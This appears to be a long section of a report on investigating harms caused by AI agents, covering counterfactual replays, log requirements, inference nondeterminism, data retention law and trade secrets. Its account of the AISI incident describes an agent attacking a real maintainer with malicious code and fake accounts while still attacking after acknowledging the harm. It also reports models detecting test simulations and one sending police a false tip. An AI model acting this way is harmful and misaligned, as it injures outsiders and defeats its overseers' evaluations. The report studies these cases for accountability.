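Version records, logs and training data can narrow down the possible causes, but an investigator needs a replay to test whether the woman in the peanut case would have stayed out of hospital if one thing had been different. To run this but-for test as an experiment, the investigator changes that one thing, keeps everything else the same and compares the outcomes.

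The changed element can be what Ezell and colleagues call a system factor, such as the model version, or a contextual factor, such as a web page the agent read. Mahale adopts five kinds of change from earlier work by Jaineet Shah:

- let a step choose again
- make a step take a particular action
- replace what a tool returned, for example with a corrected allergen page
- change the text the model receives, for example by restoring the allergy note
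- replace the model or its instructions, for example with the version from the day before

Deleting a step altogether is not on the list, because it puts the system in a situation that never arises in normal use.

### What two hundred replays could show

Suppose the log shows that the scaffolding cut the allergy note, that the restaurant's page listed peanuts, and that the new model ordered the noodles anyway. The delivery company says the old model would have asked about allergies first. To test this, an expert replays the order 100 times on each version, with the same shortened prompt and the saved copy of the page. A run counts as a wrong order if the agent orders a dish with peanuts, and as safe if it asks about allergies first. The new model places 41 wrong orders and the old one 3. (All these figures are invented.)

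The court is asking how likely it is that the old model would not have ordered the noodles that evening, given that the new one did. This is a narrower question than which model is worse. Statisticians call this likelihood the probability of necessity. The two error rates give a minimum for it, but not its exact value.

Imagine 1,000 evenings exactly like that one. The new model would place a wrong order on about 410 of them, and the old model on about 30. Even if all 30 fall among the 410, there are still 380 evenings on which the new model fails and the old one would not have. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 380 out of 410:

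(0.41 − 0.03) / 0.41 ≈ 0.93

If some of the old model's errors fell on evenings that the new model handled well, the probability would be higher.

A court that requires "more likely than not" needs a probability above 0.5, and the minimum exceeds that whenever the old model's error rate is less than half the new one's. If the old model had placed 25 wrong orders, the minimum would be only 0.39. The replays would then neither establish nor rule out that the update was the probable cause, because the true probability could be anything from 0.39 to 1.

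The figure of 0.93 depends on the replays matching the evening in everything except the model, and on both models behaving as they would with a real customer. It is also affected by chance. With 100 runs each, the usual 95 per cent ranges are about 32 to 51 per cent for the new model and 1 to 8.5 per cent for the old. At the ends least favourable to the claimant, the minimum falls to about 0.73, which is still enough. The calculation covers only the step from the update to the order, so the court has to decide separately whether the product was defective and whether the noodles caused the allergic reaction.

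The expert can use the same method to test the missing note:

| Replay | Wrong orders in 100 | Minimum probability that this element was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| New model, note missing, as on the evening | 41 | – |
| Old model, note missing | 3 | 0.93 |
| New model, note restored | 1 | 0.98 |

The two probabilities can add up to more than 1, as they do here, because a harm can have several but-for causes. Either the old model or the full prompt would probably have prevented this harm on its own. Proving that the delivery company's software had cut the note would therefore not rule out the developer's update as a cause.

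Changing one element at a time can also miss causes when either of two errors would have produced the harm on its own. The expert then has to correct both in the same replay to see the outcome change.

### Scoring every step of a long trajectory

The peanut case has a short log and a few obvious suspects. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, and an investigator may want a score for each one. Mahale shows that a natural way of scoring them can go badly wrong, and compares three measures:

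- **Total effect with fresh randomness.** One step chooses again, and so does every later step, with new random numbers.
- **Total effect with the original randomness.** One step chooses again, and the later steps reuse their random numbers from the original run. They may still act differently, because they may receive different information.
- **Direct effect.** One step chooses again, and every later step repeats its original action.

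Each measure is the average outcome after the change minus the original run's outcome. The mediated effect is the total effect with the original randomness minus the direct effect. It is the part of the total effect that comes from changing what later steps do.

Mahale applies these measures to an artificial chain of four steps, numbered 0 to 3, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Step 1 represents a retrieval, such as looking up a web page, and is a coin flip. Step 3 represents a tool call and produces the same value as step 1 nine times in ten, and the opposite value otherwise. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the original run, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

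| Measure | Step 0 (affects nothing) | Step 1 (retrieval) | Step 2 (affects nothing) | Step 3 (tool call) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect, fresh randomness | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total effect, original randomness | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Direct effect | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mediated effect | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, the useless step 0 gets the same score as the decisive step 1. Replaying step 0 makes step 1 flip its coin again, because step 1 comes later, and the average outcome drops from 1 to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every possible run of this chain, so more replays would not tell the steps apart.

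When the replay uses the original randomness, changing step 0 doesn't change step 1's result, so step 0 correctly scores zero. When step 1 itself changes to 0, the tool call copies that value and the outcome falls to 0. This happens half the time, so the average outcome is 0.5 and step 1's effect is −0.50.

The two hundred replays of the peanut order use fresh randomness but avoid this confusion, because one set of replays is compared with another instead of with the single original run. The same comparison works on Mahale's chain. The average outcome is 0.5 whether step 0 keeps its original value or is rerun along with the later steps, so the difference is zero. For step 1, the average is 0.95 if it keeps its original value and 0.5 if it is rerun. An investigator should therefore always also replay the unchanged run, as a control group.

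Reusing the original randomness also has a weakness, because a step that had an effect can still score zero. Suppose the tool call had drawn the one-in-ten chance of doing the opposite of step 1, the retrieval. One of the two steps would then always be 1 and the other 0, so the outcome would be 0.5 whatever step 1 did. Step 1 would have a direct effect of size 0.25, but the tool call would cancel it, and step 1 would score exactly zero. The cancellation is exact only because the two steps have equal weight in the outcome, but Mahale does not know how often something similar happens in real systems.

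A zero can also mean that a step had no choice to make. The scaffolding that cut the allergy note is ordinary code that makes the same cut every time, so rerunning it would change nothing. It would score zero even though it is a likely cause of the harm. Mahale calls such a zero the absence of a measurement. To test that step, the investigator has to restore the note by hand.

Direct effects also need careful interpretation, because they can describe behaviour that the agent would rarely show. For example, if a replay changes step 1 to 0 but holds the tool call at 1, it follows a path that the chain would take only one time in ten on its own.

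Even a sound method may identify a cause in a different sense from the one the court has in mind. Shah's rule selects the last step that still affects the outcome. In 60 runs of the chain, that was the tool call every time, but the step with the largest total effect, measured with the original randomness, was the retrieval in 52. Both answers are reasonable, so an expert who tells a court which step "caused" a harm should say whether that means the step with the largest effect on the outcome or the last step that affected it.

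All these results come from constructed examples, not deployed systems. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether companies' records identify the steps that matter, but did not run it because no live regulated system was available.

### Why identical settings can give different answers

Reusing the original random numbers helps only if the model otherwise gives the same output for the same input, and it often does not. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which an open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave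 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding the sum drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order of the steps can therefore change the result. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. The difference is usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that word.

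Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed the service. In a test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 55, then fell to 42 after the lab improved part of the code. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described building the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models. Mahale cautions that answers may still differ on another type of chip or version of the software.

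An expert without such a system can still run useful replays, but should first replay the order in several batches with nothing changed. If the rate of wrong orders varies by five percentage points between these batches, a three-point difference after a change is not evidence that the change had an effect. Mahale would forbid reporting any effect smaller than this background variation. The gap between 41 and 3 wrong orders is far too large for rounding to explain.

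### The records a replay needs

Mahale sorts twelve requirements for the records into levels. A company that meets the first four can reconstruct the steps of a run, which most existing monitoring tools already allow. Meeting the next five lets it replay the run with one step changed. The last three help the result withstand a challenge from the opposing party in a dispute.

| Requirement | What the company has to do | Can it be added after the incident? |
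|---|---|---|
| **To reconstruct the trajectory** | | |
| 1. Order of steps | Number each step and note whose output it used | Partly, from timestamps |
| 2. Type of step | Mark it as a model call, tool call, retrieval and so on | Usually |
| 3. Content | Keep every input and output, or a hash with the content retrievable | **No**, unless someone else has a copy |
| 4. Outcome rule | Save the exact rule that produces the decision, with no model involved in it | Only if the old code survives |
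| **To replay it** | | |
| 5. Randomness | Derive each random number from the run, step and replay numbers alone | **No** |
| 6. Word probabilities | Save the model's probabilities at each choice | Only roughly, by rerunning the same model |
| 7. Hardware and software | Record the model, chip and program versions | Only from other release records |
| 8. Tool safety | State which tools are safe to run again | Yes |
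| 9. Outside information | Save what each tool read, and when | **No**, unless an archive has it |
| **To defend the result** | | |
| 10. Retention | Keep the logs as long as the technical documentation | **No**, once the logs are gone |
| 11. Several companies | Name who holds each part, and share an identifier | Partly, by matching times and content |
| 12. Honest reporting | Give effects with a plus or minus sign, and count the cases with no valid result | Yes |

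Requirement 5 is the only one that Mahale says a company cannot add later. The answers for the other requirements follow from what each record contains. A company that keeps a full activity log and a signed manifest already meets much of requirements 1 to 3 and 7.

Requirement 5 adds little work if engineers build it in from the start. Many programs take random numbers one after another from a single sequence, so one extra step in a replay changes the number that each later step gets. Deriving each number from the step's position avoids this. Otherwise, investigators cannot give the later steps their original random numbers and have to compare large groups of replays instead.

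Requirement 6 is needed because changing the prompt also changes the model's probabilities for the next word, so the same random number may select a different one. In Mahale's simulations, when 18 per cent of the probability had shifted, the best method still chose the same word 82 per cent of the time. Reusing the random number did so between 0.4 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on vocabulary size and the spread of the probabilities. The best method needs the original probabilities, and saving them is the most expensive item on the list. Mahale has not tried this on a language model, and accepts that a company could drop the requirement if it tolerated wider margins of error.

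Requirement 12 is meant to prevent misleading percentages. A document retrieved for a loan application might support approval but also cause a later check to flag the application. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. An expert who reported the mediated share would have to give it as 133 per cent.

The replays of the peanut order need only part of this list: the full prompt, the saved page, both model versions, their settings and a clear rule for what counts as a wrong order. They do not need the original random numbers or word probabilities. No company has tried to meet all twelve requirements, and Mahale's estimates of their cost are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

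### How the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has replayed a real incident from its own tests. In July 2026, it was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations it had no permission to target. Nine of those 10 runs used Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

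The behaviour appeared in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. At that rate, a single replay under the same conditions would miss it about four times in five, so a company that reruns an incident once and sees nothing wrong has shown very little. Ten replays in a row would all miss it about one time in ten.

In the log of the worst run, the model described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise, which seemed to explain the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistaken belief accounted for it. During long tasks, a model regularly condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model carry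 on, with a simulator in place of the real tools. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even after 16 edits. If the attacks had depended on the mistaken belief, correcting it should have stopped at least some of them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model arrives at whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. An investigator with only the log could easily have mistaken the model's excuse for the cause.

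Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack made much more difference. With that section and the 16 edits, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The probability that the lack of such an instruction was necessary for the attack is therefore at least 0.88, by the formula from the peanut case: (1.00 − 0.12) / 1.00 = 0.88. That figure is for the simulated runs with the edited summary, and it applies to the original incident only if the model behaves the same way in both.

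A replay can mislead investigators if the model recognises that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it showed too much awareness of being in one. A wider evaluation used 100 invented scenarios, and in 89 per cent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the tools' results were fabricated.

The wider evaluation also shows that versions can be hard to compare. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain in real use. In the peanut case, too, one version could notice that the order was a replay and become more careful, and the gap between 41 and 3 would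 then partly measure its ability to spot a test.

AISI's researchers had unredacted transcripts, full reasoning traces and versions of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. An expert working for an injured person would need a court order or the developer's cooperation to get similar access.

### Whether software can find the faulty step from the log

Replaying every step of a long trajectory is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to read the log and identify the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this method, Who&When, built from the failures of 127 systems in which several agents work together. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and if there are several, it uses the earliest.

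This is a but-for definition, yet the experts who labelled the data applied it by reading the logs. Three of them spent about 84 hours on 184 failures. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and sometimes disagreed at first, but they discussed the uncertain cases until they reached a consensus.

The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, but the exact step in only 14.2 per cent. On the longer logs from a carefully built system, the highest accuracy in identifying the step was 8.77 per cent.

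Newer models have done better, but they are still not accurate enough for a court to rely on. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, checking a log one step at a time, found the right step in 11 to 32 per cent of cases across Who&When and TraceElephant, a later benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). None of the three is among the strongest models available now, so these figures may understate what is possible. Specialised methods can do better than simply having a model read the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how a mistake spreads from step to step and outperforms the methods it compares on both parts of Who&When, but it too finds the right agent much more often than the right step.

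Part of the difficulty may come from requiring a single answer. In the peanut case, "the scaffolding cut the note" and "the allergen filter searched the wrong text" are both good answers, but a test that accepts only the earlier one would mark the other wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several perspectives on which steps caused a failure, and also grades the reasons a model gives.

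For now, such tools are best used to shortlist steps for replay. If one flags five steps out of 300, an expert can replay those five first. The replays then provide the evidence, so how the expert chose the steps matters less.

### Retired models, changed websites and unsafe tools

Developers withdraw old versions of their models, and a lawsuit may begin long after the version that caused an injury was withdrawn. If the developer kept the files, an expert can still run that version, though perhaps only with old software and chips. Otherwise the expert has to use the closest surviving version. The test then changes the model as well as the element being tested, so the result is much weaker evidence. Dated results from earlier tests could partly make up for this. If the developer had tested the old model on similar orders before replacing it, the results would indicate how often it asked about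 allergies, though not with this woman's prompt.

Websites change too. If the expert lets the agent read the restaurant's current page, a different result could come from the page rather than the model. The saved copy solves this only while the agent repeats its original steps. The old model might open another restaurant's menu, which nobody saved, or ask the woman a question she was never asked. The expert can look for an archived copy of the menu, or assume a reply from the woman and state that assumption.

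Replays that leave the recorded path should be counted separately. Suppose that, of the 100 replays on the old model, 3 end in a wrong order, 90 in a question about allergies, and 7 on pages that no longer exist. Treating all seven as wrong orders, which is the worst assumption for the claimant, raises the old model's error rate to 10 per cent. With the updated model's error rate at 41 per cent, the minimum probability that the update was necessary is then (0.41 − 0.10) / 0.41, or about 0.76. Her case holds even on this assumption, which is more convincing than an expert's guess about what the missing pages contained.

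Some tools are unsafe to run again. If the ordering tool had been live, the two hundred replays would have sent out at least 44 dishes containing peanuts. Mahale wants companies to sort their tools in advance into those that change nothing, those that can repeat an action without further effect, those whose effects someone can undo, and those that are unsafe to repeat. Replay software should refuse to run the unsafe ones and record each refusal, because silently skipping a step could distort the result.

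A simulated tool can replace an unsafe one, as in AISI's replays, but the model may detect the simulation if the tool's replies are unrealistic. In the peanut case, the expert can avoid this problem by stopping each run when the agent tries to place an order. The agent has already chosen the dish by then, so the ordering tool's reply can't affect that choice.

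## Users' privacy and the retention of conversations

An expert needs the full prompt to replay the peanut order, but that prompt is one of the most private records the delivery company holds. It includes the woman's last 20 orders, and many people tell general chatbots far more than that, including details of their debts, marriages and symptoms. A company that keeps every prompt can explain more accidents, but it also accumulates private conversations, nearly all from people who came to no harm.

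Privacy limits what outsiders can learn. Ezell and colleagues note that companies report to public incident databases voluntarily and that these databases usually leave out sensitive material such as reasoning traces. An investigator therefore depends on the company's files and how long it keeps them.

### How long providers keep conversations

OpenAI's usual deletion period is 30 days, but it starts at different moments. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets out the rules for consumers. OpenAI's separate page for developers covers its API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

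| Use | How long OpenAI keeps the conversation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days |
| API, logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days by default |
| API, features that store conversations or agents' work | Often until the customer deletes them |
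| API with zero data retention | Not kept after processing, with exceptions |

OpenAI can keep deleted chats for longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it. It can also keep API logs for longer to protect its services or other people from harm, and its page for developers gives no maximum period. The 30-day limit does not apply to chats that OpenAI had already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Such a chat may remain stored for years, but the user could not easily prove it was hers.

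Consumers can choose in their settings whether OpenAI trains on their chats. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company does not train on temporary chats. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer agrees.

Developers may keep chats much longer if users allow training on them. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. Google's rules for its Gemini app that year set a default of 18 months, which users could change, and allowed up to three years for chats that human reviewers had read.

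In the peanut case, the delivery company uses the model through an API. Under rules like OpenAI's, the developer would normally delete its copy of the prompt after 30 days. The woman has no account with the developer, so she can't change a setting to prevent this. A ChatGPT user who never deletes anything has years of chats, but can't see the system prompt or the full results of every tool call in them.

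### How zero data retention works

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review their content. Customers need OpenAI's approval and must accept extra requirements, including responsibility for how their own users behave.

OpenAI's page for developers lists several exceptions:

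- Some features are not eligible because they store data. They include OpenAI's own services for running agents, saving conversations and fine-tuning models.
- If a scan suggests that an uploaded image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review.
- After notifying the customer in writing, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its software flags.
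- Outside services that receive data from the model follow their own retention rules.

Two similar agents can therefore leave very different records. If the delivery company builds its agent on OpenAI's agent service, OpenAI keeps the stored data until the company deletes it. If the company writes its own scaffolding and uses an eligible OpenAI text service with zero retention, OpenAI has no prompt to disclose. The company can still keep its own copy. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors to ask whether companies that choose zero retention kept other evidence.

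Zero retention also makes misuse harder to detect. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that existing safety checks assess each interaction separately, but some serious risks show up only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then planned to let them keep the data on their own servers or with approved cloud companies instead.

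OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrow warning signal without the conversation. Such a signal would help little in the peanut case, because an ordinary dinner order does not look like misuse. The customer must set up storage that it controls, and any prompts kept there would be better evidence than the signal. In another version, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it, so a court order could presumably open them.

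### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The longest dispute over such records arose from copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They say that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT reproduces them. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it does so.

In January 2025, the news organisations asked the court to make OpenAI preserve these logs. OpenAI replied that it had no way to pick out only the conversations that referred to the organisations' articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...".

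The order included chats that users had deleted themselves. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API use. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses whose API contracts provided for zero data retention.

OpenAI called the demand a speculative overreach that broke its promises to users. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. Dataconomy reports that he rejected OpenAI's argument about European data-protection law and pointed out that the company's terms of service allow it to preserve data for legal reasons.

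OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang filed the order confirming this on 9 October. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that the company must still keep logs it had already saved and chats from accounts that the Times had flagged. OpenAI said in October that it still held limited data from April to September, under restricted access, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

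The two sides also disagreed about how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The news organisations later asked for a sample of 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI agreed to de-identify the sample but then refused to hand over all of it. Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to hand over the full sample.

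In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI objected that courts do not let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. On appeal, OpenAI (2025) described the order as "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court. The news organisations dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

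OpenAI's best argument was that very few of the conversations were relevant. In another letter, OpenAI (2025) cited the news organisations' own estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the sampled conversations contained relevant output, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. But measuring how often something rare happens requires a large sample that includes conversations in which it did not happen. OpenAI offered to search the logs itself, which would have exposed far fewer people but required the news organisations to trust their opponent's search.

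Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the privacy objection and the proposed search. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) says Stein thought Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in an earlier wiretap case because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

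De-identification nearly made the sample useless as evidence. On 15 December 2025, OpenAI produced it with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for collecting evidence. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), that version still hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

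In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The news organisations asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI is hiding important evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). The motion alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. It also alleges that OpenAI already had tools for searching its logs and had de-identified 78 million conversations by June 2023. The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown systematic copying.

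OpenAI disputes the allegations and says the news organisations want to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. In early November, the parties were also waiting for a decision on whether the case could be settled without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

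If OpenAI could have searched its logs in early 2025, the court might have ordered it to preserve only the relevant conversations. A company that can find and preserve individual records is better able to oppose an order that covers all its users.

### Whether "we may be sued" justifies keeping everything

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most stored conversations, because they belong to an account or identify people in their text. Four of its rules affect retention:

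- **Purpose limitation** (Article 5(1)(b)): the company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways that are incompatible with them.
- **Data minimisation** (Article 5(1)(c)): it may process only the data that those purposes require.
- **Storage limitation** (Article 5(1)(e)): it may keep data that identifies people only as long as the purposes require.
- **Erasure** (Article 17): it must delete a person's data on request in certain cases, for example when it no longer needs the data. It may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to bring or defend legal claims.

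None of these rules sets a number of days, so a company that deletes prompts after 30 days has chosen that period itself.

The delivery company has a reasonable argument for keeping more records. When the order was placed, it looked like thousands of harmless ones, and the log may be gone by the time the woman complains. In a 2019 case about cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the EU's Court of Justice held that an interest in collecting data must be real and not hypothetical. Earlier burglaries in the building met that test. A delivery company whose agent has already sent allergens to several customers could argue that its interest is also real.

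That argument covers only the records that a claim would need, such as the prompt, the allergen page, the profile history and the model version, and not a chat about a birthday present. Allergies are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, but Article 9(2)(f) allows companies to process it when they need it for legal claims. The delivery company can therefore probably keep a limited record of each order for a fixed period, but not every conversation indefinitely.

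A general chatbot is a harder case because the conversation itself can do the harm, for example by encouraging a suicidal user. The developer therefore cannot limit its records to purchases. It could keep conversations longer when its software detects a serious risk, but it would lose the ones the software misses.

A duty to keep records under EU or national law, such as the AI Act's logging rules, also overrides a request for erasure, but an American court order alone does not. Stein's point about OpenAI's terms of service would probably matter little in Europe, because telling users that the company may keep their data does not make keeping it necessary.

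### The risk of a breach

The longer a company keeps conversations, the more a thief can take. If use is steady, a company that keeps prompts for a year holds about 12 times as many as one that deletes them after 30 days. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories.

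Copies that staff make for an investigation add to the danger. In the case behind the Court of Justice's 2022 *Digi* judgment, a Hungarian internet provider copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault and forgot to delete it. A hacker got into the database about 18 months later. The court accepted that making the copy could be lawful, but held that the company could not keep it for longer than it needed to run its tests and correct the errors. The same reasoning would apply to data that a company copies to replay an incident.

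### What each safeguard costs as evidence

A company can replace each customer's name with a random code and store the list of names separately. The log remains almost as useful as evidence while the list exists, but without the list, it may be impossible to find a particular customer's records. The code also gives limited privacy protection, because a prompt may contain an address or an employer's name.

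Software can remove such details from the text. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes one tool that finds names and bank account numbers. A stricter filter might also remove the peanut allergy, since it is health information. The investigator then couldn't tell from the prompt whether the filter or the scaffolding had removed the allergy note. The filter should therefore leave a marker wherever it removes something, and the company should keep the encrypted original for as long as it keeps the log.

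Encrypting each order with a separate key limits how much a thief or a curious employee can read. The company can leave the keys with another department or an outside custodian. It can erase an order, even from backups, by destroying that order's key. The unreadable entry can stay in the log's hash chain, so the remaining entries still pass the integrity check. But accidentally losing a key also permanently destroys the evidence in that entry, and deliberately destroying one after a complaint should count as destroying evidence.

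A short default retention period protects most users' privacy and loses little of the evidence that injured people need, provided that a complaint freezes the relevant log at once. The delivery company could delete prompts after 30 days unless a customer reports an illness, asks for a refund or quotes the order number in a complaint. This rule fails when people discover the harm late. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and a rejected job applicant may suspect a hiring tool only after months. The freeze should also cover the version records and a small de-identified sample of similar orders, so that an expert can compare them with the woman's order.

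The company can require employees to give a reason before opening a conversation, and can record each time a conversation is opened. These measures leave the evidence intact, and the access record can help show who might have altered an entry. But they slow investigations, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its engineers were looking for the faults behind Claude's poor answers.

Different people can also see different parts of one record. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a separate view for each role, with the same action identifier in every view and a link back to the same source. An auditor might see permissions and policy versions. Someone affected by another person's agent might need only the action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to get a correction.

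Shi and DiFranzo warn that a shortened account may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. In the peanut case, a view that hid the woman's 20 earlier orders would protect her privacy but conceal why the prompt was too long. An independent expert should be able to open the full record when a view leaves such a question unanswered.

The app could also give each user a copy of her own log, with the company's signature and a timestamp to reveal any later changes. The user would still have this copy after the company deleted its own. But people lose phones, and a claimant could withhold a log that hurts her case. The company may leave its system prompt out of the copy to protect trade secrets. And a user's copy does not help a stranger whom the agent harmed.

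### When the injured person wants the log kept

After an injury, many users want their conversations kept, though arguments for quick deletion usually assume that users want them gone. The woman in the peanut case has already told the hospital about her allergy. She worries less about keeping it private than about the delivery company deleting the proof that she also told the app.

Under Article 18(1)(c) of the GDPR, if the company no longer needs her data but she needs it for a legal claim, she can require the company to keep it and restrict its use. She has to ask while the data still exists. The app could make this easier with a button beside each order that saves that order's log.

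The company could hardly cite a customer's own privacy as a reason to withhold the log of her order from her. It might have to hide details about other people, such as a dinner guest's medication that she had mentioned. The log could also count against her if it showed that she had switched off the allergy warnings. If she deletes her chat after deciding to sue, she may be destroying evidence.

Letting users choose longer retention in advance would help some, particularly those with severe allergies. But few people expect software to injure them, so most would probably leave the setting alone. Keeping records of purchases and other actions outside the conversation for longer than the conversation itself would protect more people without storing everything they say.

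The conflict is sharper when the injured person is not the user. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan the harassment of his former wife. She would want the conversation kept, even if he wanted it deleted. The GDPR's exception for legal claims does not explicitly require the claim to be the company's own, so the company could rely on it to refuse his request for erasure. But the company would have to know about her claim. If he deletes the chat that night, OpenAI would normally remove it within 30 days, possibly before she learns it existed.

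## Giving evidence without giving away trade secrets

The prompt from the peanut order contains the woman's private history and the delivery company's standing instructions, which a rival app might want to copy. Developers have more valuable secrets, above all the weights of their models. But most questions about what caused a harm are about how a system behaved, which a company can often show without revealing how it built the system.

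### What companies want to protect

| Secret | Value to a competitor | Use to an attacker | What a causal question usually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high, because whoever has the files has the model | Allow a thief to run the model without its safeguards | The model's answers to test prompts, and a check that it is the right version |
| Training methods | High | Limited | Often nothing |
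| Data sources | High | Show where to plant poisoned text | Dates, hashes and a description of the suspect data |
| System prompt | Moderate | Helps in writing text that gets round it | The full wording |
| Safety filters | Moderate | High, because the rules show what gets past them | What the filter examined and decided |

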